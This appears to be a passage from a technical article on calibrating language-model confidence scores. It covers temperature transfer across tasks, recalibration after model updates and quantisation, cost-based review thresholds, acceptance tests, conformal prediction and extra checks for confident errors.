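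Shift can damage the ranking of answers as well as their calibration. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap between the classifiers and a perfect ordering grew as the corruption got stronger. Some of that growth would occur even without worse ranking, since the gap tends to widen when accuracy falls. Refitting Platt scaling will not remove any part of the growth that does come from worse ranking.

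### Carrying a temperature to a new task

Language models are often used on new tasks, usually without labelled data. A temperature fitted in one domain can generalise to others, so *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is too strong as a general rule when it says that such a temperature does not, and proposes changing the model's training instead. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested carried-over temperatures on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, it fitted one temperature on the other 56. It also tested free-form answers on six question-answering datasets (MRQA), where the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No". The table shows average ECE.

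| Temperature | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| Carried over from other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Predicted by Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Fitted on the task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

The carried-over temperature removed more than half of the error on MMLU, and a little under half on MRQA.

Thermometer is a small network that predicts a temperature for a task it has not seen. It predicts a temperature from the language model's final hidden state for each of the task's unlabelled prompts, and the average of these is used for the whole task. Shen and colleagues trained the network on labelled questions from other tasks by minimising log-loss, with an added term that mildly favoured temperatures near 1. Giving each prompt its own temperature worked slightly less well than using the average.

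In the document example, Thermometer could find 7.4 only if the new documents produced hidden states like those of some training task on which the model was equally overconfident. The results reflect this dependence. On MMLU, predicted temperatures beat ordinary fitting whenever the new subject had fewer than thirty labels. On 23 BIG-bench tasks, which are more varied, the method did no better than a carried-over temperature for LLaMA, within the margin of error, but for FLAN-T5-XL it did better on 20 of the 23. Temperatures predicted from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

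A later method, described in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), needs no labels from any task. It runs a base model and the post-trained model on the same unlabelled questions, keeps the questions on which both choose the same option, and fits the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

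Questions on which the models disagree would distort the fit, because the base model's confidence then refers to a different answer. Luo and colleagues claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite if the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an even share of the probability. This is true with two options, but with four the best temperature can be finite, for example when the base model's top answer is a close second for the post-trained model. Such questions still tend to push the temperature up.

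On MMLU, the method lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.7% from fitting on each subject's small labelled set. It lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%, using a base version of Gemma as the reference.

The method depends on the base model being calibrated on the new task. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often calibrated when they answer directly, but not when they reason first. The method also cannot detect outdated facts. If a tax threshold has changed, both models may give the old figure with high confidence.

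Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the distance between tasks matters most:

- *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) carried a learned correction between question-answering datasets. ECE fell by 13.9 percentage points on average, less than with a fit on the target dataset. Transfer worked fairly reliably between trivia and science questions, but less well to or from PopQA, which contains many obscure people and things.
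- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a case of outright harm. One version of its method relies on how token probability relates to agreement among answers. Carried from one set of maths problems to another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.
- *SCOPE* (2026) sets thresholds for language models that judge which of two responses is better, aiming for at most 10% errors among accepted judgements. Thresholds from an easier benchmark gave up to 20% errors on a harder one. In the opposite direction errors were only 3.5% to 6.7%, which meets the target but means that the system abstained more than it had to.

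The *SCOPE* result gives a team that must launch before it has labels a reason to calibrate on questions harder than those it expects. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends a separate temperature for every model and every new domain, because fitting one number to a small labelled set takes little effort.

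### Model updates and compression

An update can change a model's calibration greatly even when its name and size stay the same, so only a new measurement can show whether a fitted correction still works. Luo and colleagues measured three successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same medical questions. ECE was 14.9% after fine-tuning on example responses, 25.1% after direct preference optimisation, and 25.2% after a final round of reinforcement learning. A temperature fitted to the first version would probably have left the second overconfident, but one fitted to the second might have still worked for the third.

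Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the logits and which of the model's answers are right. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with versions compressed by quantisation or by deleting weights or layers. Even mild compression, such as 4-bit quantisation, turned 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers into wrong ones. The median confidence in these new errors was still around 0.4 to 0.6.

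That confidence is less alarming than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had already recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression. Half of all answers with a calibrated score of 0.5 should be wrong, so selecting the wrong answers afterwards will always turn up some with that score. The study does not show how badly a correction fitted to the original model would perform on the compressed one.

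Wu and colleagues also found that ECE tended to improve under compression. It improved most where models had collapsed and both accuracy and confidence were near zero. A team that checks only ECE after quantising a model could therefore approve one that is almost always wrong.

### When to refit

| Change | Sign in monitoring data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, fine-tuning or quantisation | Different scores on the old calibration questions | Refit before release |
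| New prompt, answer format or solved examples | Average confidence jumps on the day of the change | Refit for the new prompt |
| New scoring method, such as 10 samples in place of 50 | The range or spacing of the scores changes | Refit for the new score |
| New topics, languages or users | The mix of inputs changes; the scores may not | Reweight old labels if they cover the new inputs, otherwise collect new ones |
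| New class shares | The shares of predicted classes change | Adjust the offset and check it on some labels |
| New facts or rules | None until someone marks recent answers | Label recent answers and refit |
| New marking standard | Accuracy jumps while inputs and scores stay the same | Mark the calibration set again and refit |

Prompt changes are easy to overlook, but a single added example doubled the calibration error in one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

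After a model update, refitting the correction on multiple-choice questions takes one new run and no new labels, because the old answer key still applies. Free-form answers must be graded again because the updated model writes different text. Running a fixed set of questions every week can also reveal an update that the provider has not announced.

A change in the scores is a reason to check the correction, but it doesn't prove that the correction has failed. If harder questions lower average confidence from 0.80 to 0.60 and accuracy also falls to 60%, the correction is working. Stable scores don't prove that it is still valid either, as the documents with a logit gap of 3 showed.

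The labels for these checks must include answers that the system accepted. Many companies label only the low-scoring answers they send to a reviewer. Such a company could have accurate figures for answers scored below 0.7 but no recent evidence about answers scored 0.95, which reach users unchecked.

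## What can a deployer conclude from a calibrated score?

A deployer can use calibrated scores to estimate the number of errors in a batch of answers and to work out whether sending an answer without review is cheaper than paying for one. The scores don't show which answers are wrong. In a hypothetical example, a support assistant answers 10,000 questions and gives each answer one of three calibrated scores.

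| Score | Answers | Expected errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 300 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 3,000 | 600 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 | 36% |

The AUROC is 0.76. If the assistant sends only the answers scored 0.95, its coverage is 60% and its error rate falls from 14% to 5%. But 300 wrong answers still reach users, and they have the same score as the 5,700 right ones, so no threshold can separate them. Refitting Platt scaling won't help because it keeps the answers in the same order.

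Something other than the score might separate the errors from the correct answers. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every answer 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. If the assistant's 300 confident errors had this cause, a text search for time units could find most of them.

Real systems can look much like this example. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and probabilities instead of text, as a judge of other models' answers. On 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was 94.7% accurate, which means it made about 200 errors. When asked to choose the better of two responses, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors.

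The figure of 300 is an average. If errors are independent, the count will fall between about 267 and 333 in 95% of such batches. The count varies more if errors cluster, for example when one outdated refund policy produces forty wrong answers in a week.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs the company 50 and a review costs 5, and that reviewers catch every error. Sending out an answer with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $50(1-p)$, so it is the cheaper choice when

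$$50(1-p) < 5, \qquad p > 0.90$$

In general the threshold is one minus the review cost divided by the error cost. In the example, the possible policies cost:

| Policy | Errors sent out | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 1,400 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Send scores of 0.80 and above | 900 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Send scores of 0.95 only | 300 | 4,000 | 35,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

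A miscalibrated score can put answers on the wrong side of the threshold. If the middle group's raw score is 0.92 instead of 0.80, the company sends out those answers too and pays 15,000 more. If the top group's score is 0.88 instead of 0.95, the company reviews everything, which also costs 15,000 more.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias of $\mu$ in the scores moves the effective threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau - \mu$, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. The rise is steady only if scores occur all along the range. In the example, a bias of 0.04 in either direction changes no decision, because it moves no group's score across 0.90.

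Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, applied this idea to a classifier of skin lesions. Missing a cancer is worse than making a needless referral, so any sensible threshold on the probability of cancer lies below 0.5. They fitted the temperature only to images with probabilities below 0.5. For one network, ECE in that range was 0.026 without correction, 0.008 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.006 with their method. Above 0.5, ECE was higher with their method (0.029) than with ordinary scaling (0.014), but those images would be referred under any threshold below 0.5.

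Reviewers also make mistakes. If a share $r$ of answers is still wrong after review, then a review costs $c + rL$ on average, where $c$ is its price and $L$ the cost of an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the resulting rule, which is to review when

$$p < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

The threshold in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.85 if $r = 0.05$. If $r = 0.10$, it falls to 0.80, and reviewing the middle group no longer saves anything. Costs also differ between tasks, so a company that handles both refund requests and questions about opening hours needs a separate threshold for each.

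### Is calibration needed to set a threshold?

A company can skip calibration and search for the cheapest threshold on the raw score if its costs for errors and deferrals are fixed and it has enough labelled answers. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses costs of 5 for a misrouted ticket and 1 for a deferral, which give a break-even confidence of 0.80. But a search on labelled tickets picked a threshold of 0.60 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. If the same costs applied, the classifier must have been right on more than 80% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.80, so it was underconfident in that range, and a threshold of 0.80 would have wasted money.

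*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the two approaches, with a cost of 1 for each wrong answer. Answering everything cost 0.306 per item. It reports that recalibrating and then using one cut-off saved up to 0.028 per item compared with a single cut-off on the original scores. Keeping the original scores and choosing a separate cut-off for each group of items saved just as much. The advantage of calibrated scores is mainly practical, because the company can calculate a new cut-off without another search when the price of a review changes.

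Recalibration can make decisions worse. In 23 of 24 settings, Dey and colleagues found that thresholds on a recalibrated score led to higher costs than thresholds fitted directly to the original score. In another test, with the same cost ratio as our example, their recalibration lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the 0.9 threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. If those answers were right about 90% of the time, the expected cost hardly changed, since accepting and reviewing cost the same at the threshold, but the review team's workload would have nearly quadrupled.

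Some companies let the language model decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini acted on its own once accuracy reached only about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error costs four times as much as an escalation barely improved its decisions unless it also reasoned before deciding. A deployer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold in ordinary code, provided the score it uses is calibrated.

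### What the score supports

| Question | What the deployer can conclude from the score |
|---|---|
| How many of the 6,000 answers scored 0.95 are wrong? | About 300 |
| Is it cheaper to send an answer or review it? | Compare the score with the cost threshold |
| Which batch of answers carries more risk? | The one with the lower average score, if the scores are calibrated within each batch |
| Which of the 6,000 answers are wrong? | Nothing |
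| Why are they wrong? | Nothing |
| How accurate will the model be on a new kind of question? | Nothing without new labels or an assumption about what has changed |
| Are there no confident errors? | No: a score of 0.95 implies one error in twenty |

Comparing batches requires the most care. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a score that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals. Someone who compared the two topics by average score would underestimate the difference in risk, or even misjudge which topic is riskier.

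An average over all of a model's decisions can mislead in the same way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's decisions that its average confidence was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But for individual types of decision, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from −38 to +27 percentage points.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on a score, a company can test it in seven steps:

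1. Define a correct answer and the unit that the score must cover. If an invoice has ten fields, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole invoice has only a 90% chance.
2. Divide the labelled questions into separate sets for fitting corrections, choosing between them, and the final test. Keep all answers to the same question in the same set.
3. Compute the Brier score or log-loss on the test set. Compare it with a forecast that gives every answer the overall accuracy.
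4. Draw a reliability diagram, with the number of answers at each point, and look closely at the region around the threshold.
5. Compute AUROC or AURC to see how well the score ranks answers.
6. Repeat these measurements for each important topic, language and group of users.
7. Count the errors above the threshold and read them, since they are the ones that will reach users.

The comparison in step 3 can show that a calibrated score is nearly useless. *Confidence Score Calibration Demo*, a tutorial from the American healthcare company CVS Health, uses short factual questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash and marked by a second language model. It fits isotonic regression on 1,000 questions and tests it on another 500. ECE falls from 0.428 to 0.031, but the corrected score has a Brier score of 0.233. That is only slightly better than the 0.250 from giving every answer a score of 0.48, the fraction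 of test answers that were right.

Log-loss looks even worse, at 0.793 after the correction compared with 0.692 for a constant score of 0.48. This is probably because isotonic regression gave a few answers scores at or near 0 or 1, where log-loss penalises mistakes heavily. Reporting only ECE would have hidden both problems.

The labels are also worth checking, because when a language model marks the answers, its mistakes affect the measured accuracy. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about models that write database queries, where the reported error rate depends on the criterion used to label a query correct.

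Choosing between an old and a new score also requires some protection against luck. Dey and colleagues use an imaginary bet. For each labelled question $j$, let $D_j$ be the squared error of the new score minus that of the old one, and let $B$ be the largest size that $D_j$ can have. Start with one unit of money and multiply it after each question by

$$1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}$$

where $s$ is a stake between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. The money grows when the new score does better. If the new score is really no better, the expected amount never exceeds one unit, so the chance of ending with 20 or more is at most 5%. The company adopts the new score only if the bet reaches 20. With five candidate scores the bar rises to 100.

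Dey and colleagues replayed this procedure on 47,400 random allocations of their data. The procedure adopted a score with a lower test error in 43% of the allocations, compared with 15% for a standard confidence bound, and they found no case in which it adopted a worse score.

Subgroups chosen in advance may not include the important one, so a company can also train a separate model to predict which answers are wrong, using anything known about the question and answer. Rabanser and Papernot cite work by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) showing that predicting a model's own errors is closely tied to multicalibration. If the separate model beats the confidence score on new data, the errors follow a pattern that the score doesn't reflect and the company could use. Even if it doesn't beat the score, there may still be a pattern in features the separate model wasn't given.

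### How many labelled answers?

To estimate an accuracy near 95% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

The 456 answers must all score above the threshold. At 60% coverage, a random sample needs about 760 questions to include that many, and separate estimates for ten topics need ten times as many questions. Multiple answers to the same question provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions, because they often share a mistake.

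Demonstrating a much lower error rate takes more answers. If 300 answers contain no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no errors is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 answers without an error. The assistant in the example would almost certainly fail either test, since 300 of its confident answers contain 15 errors on average.

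Checking a decision may take fewer labels. The company sends out the top group because its error rate is below 10%. Ten errors in 200 labelled answers are enough to establish this, but five in 100 don't quite, because a true rate of 10% would produce five or fewer errors almost 6% of the time.

Searching for a threshold on a small sample adds another risk, because the threshold that looks best may do so only by luck. Li and colleagues used JEV's confidence to decide when to pass a judgement to the more expensive GPT-6. When they chose the threshold by its estimated accuracy on about 100 labels, the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 45%. Choosing it by a lower confidence bound on the accuracy cut that chance to about 5%.

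### What conformal methods add

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds with a limited number of labels, even if the score is badly calibrated. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions it works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled questions, and for each one compute one minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
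2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, return every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

If a new question's options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first three. The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the old ones. The new question's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the sets are larger.

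The 90% is an average over the calibration set, the new input and its true answer, according to *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026). An unlucky calibration set can therefore give too low a threshold for every later question. With 99 labelled questions, a set's long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 by about one. Coverage can also be 99% for three quarters of users and 63% for the rest, and still average 90%. A finite calibration set cannot guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions, for much the same reason that nobody can verify the probability of a single answer.

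"Coverage" here means how often the set contains the right answer, not the share of questions that the system answers. Because the word has both meanings, people often mistake a 90% conformal guarantee for a guarantee that 90% of the accepted answers are right. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the error rate among accepted answers from the guarantee about a set.

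*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that some conformal methods for abstention control the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. In the support example, that chance is 300 in 10,000, or 3%, although 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. A system that answered only a tenth of questions and got 30% of its answers wrong would have the same 3% chance.

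Controlling the error rate among accepted answers is harder because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. Suppose one of ten accepted answers is wrong. If a higher threshold removes a correct answer, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. Standard conformal risk control assumes this can't happen. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes alternatives, including COIN, which chooses the threshold using an upper confidence bound on this error rate.

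None of these methods improves the ranking. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a result by Kotte that any method must abstain on at least a share

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of questions to bring an error rate of $\mu$ down to $\alpha$. For the assistant, reducing 14% to 5% requires abstaining on at least 9.5% of questions, which only a perfect ranking could achieve. With its three scores, the assistant has to abstain on 40%. A conformal method would attach a guarantee to that threshold but could not narrow the gap.

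For longer responses, a conformal method can split the text into separate claims and delete those with low scores, so that everything left is true with a chosen probability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on biographies, maths problems and search questions. At strict settings, the method often deleted so much that the response was empty or useless, even though an empty response counts as fully factual. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or when the material given to the model contained distractors. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the model's quantisation or sampling temperature after calibration can invalidate the guarantee even when the questions stay the same.

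### Choosing a stronger check

A deployer needs information beyond the score to find some of the 300 confident errors. The main options differ in the access they need and the errors they are likely to miss.

| Check | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The model's text output | One more answer for each sample | Mistakes the model makes every time |
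| A second model | An interface to that model | One call or more | Mistakes both models make |
| A probe | The model's hidden states, and labelled answers to train on | Very little | Errors on kinds of question absent from its training |
| Verification against sources | A reliable source that covers the question | A search, plus a check of each claim | Claims the source doesn't cover, or gets wrong |

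In the support example, suppose such a check flags half of the wrong answers in the top group and 5% of the right ones. If the company reviews everything flagged, it reviews 150 wrong answers and 285 right ones. Avoiding 150 errors saves 7,500 and the reviews cost 2,175. That leaves 5,325, or about 0.89 per answer checked, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than that.

Flagging answers at random would lose money. Flagging saves money only if more than 10% of the flagged answers are wrong, which is the same cost threshold as before. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly concludes that breaking each question into parts and evaluating them with extra calls is worth the expense only when wrong answers cost enough.

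A company should measure how well a check catches confident errors specifically, because a check that finds most errors overall may find few of these. Confident errors are scarce, and 1,000 labelled answers from the top confidence group contain only about 50.

Adding a second model may not catch confident errors. Li and colleagues kept JEV's verdict when its confidence was high and passed the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, this was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements and typically answers in 0.15 seconds, compared with $12 and 1.9 seconds for GPT-6. But JEV's confident errors still pass, because only the uncertain cases go to GPT-6. Checking the confident cases with other low-priced models might not catch these errors either. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three such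 language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

Probes take little compute to run, but most commercial interfaces don't return hidden states, and how much a probe helps depends on the task. Dey and colleagues compared predictors trained on the same labels, some using hidden states and others using all the option probabilities and the chosen option. Hidden states clearly improved the Brier score in two of eight combinations of model and test, by about 0.01 in each. The other six comparisons were inconclusive.

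A check that takes a lot of compute can also help without being run on every answer. Dey and colleagues suggest running it once on a set of unlabelled questions and using its judgements in place of labels to recalibrate a score that takes less compute. This can correct the average confidence on new questions, but it doesn't improve the ranking of answers.

Verification against sources is the only one of the four that brings in outside evidence about each answer, so it can catch an outdated fact that the model repeats in every sample and a second model accepts. The check can take little computation. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as or better than language models prompted to rate the claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their tests assumed that the system had already found a text containing the answer.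 In practice, someone has to maintain the documents and the search has to find the right one, which may take far more resources than the check.
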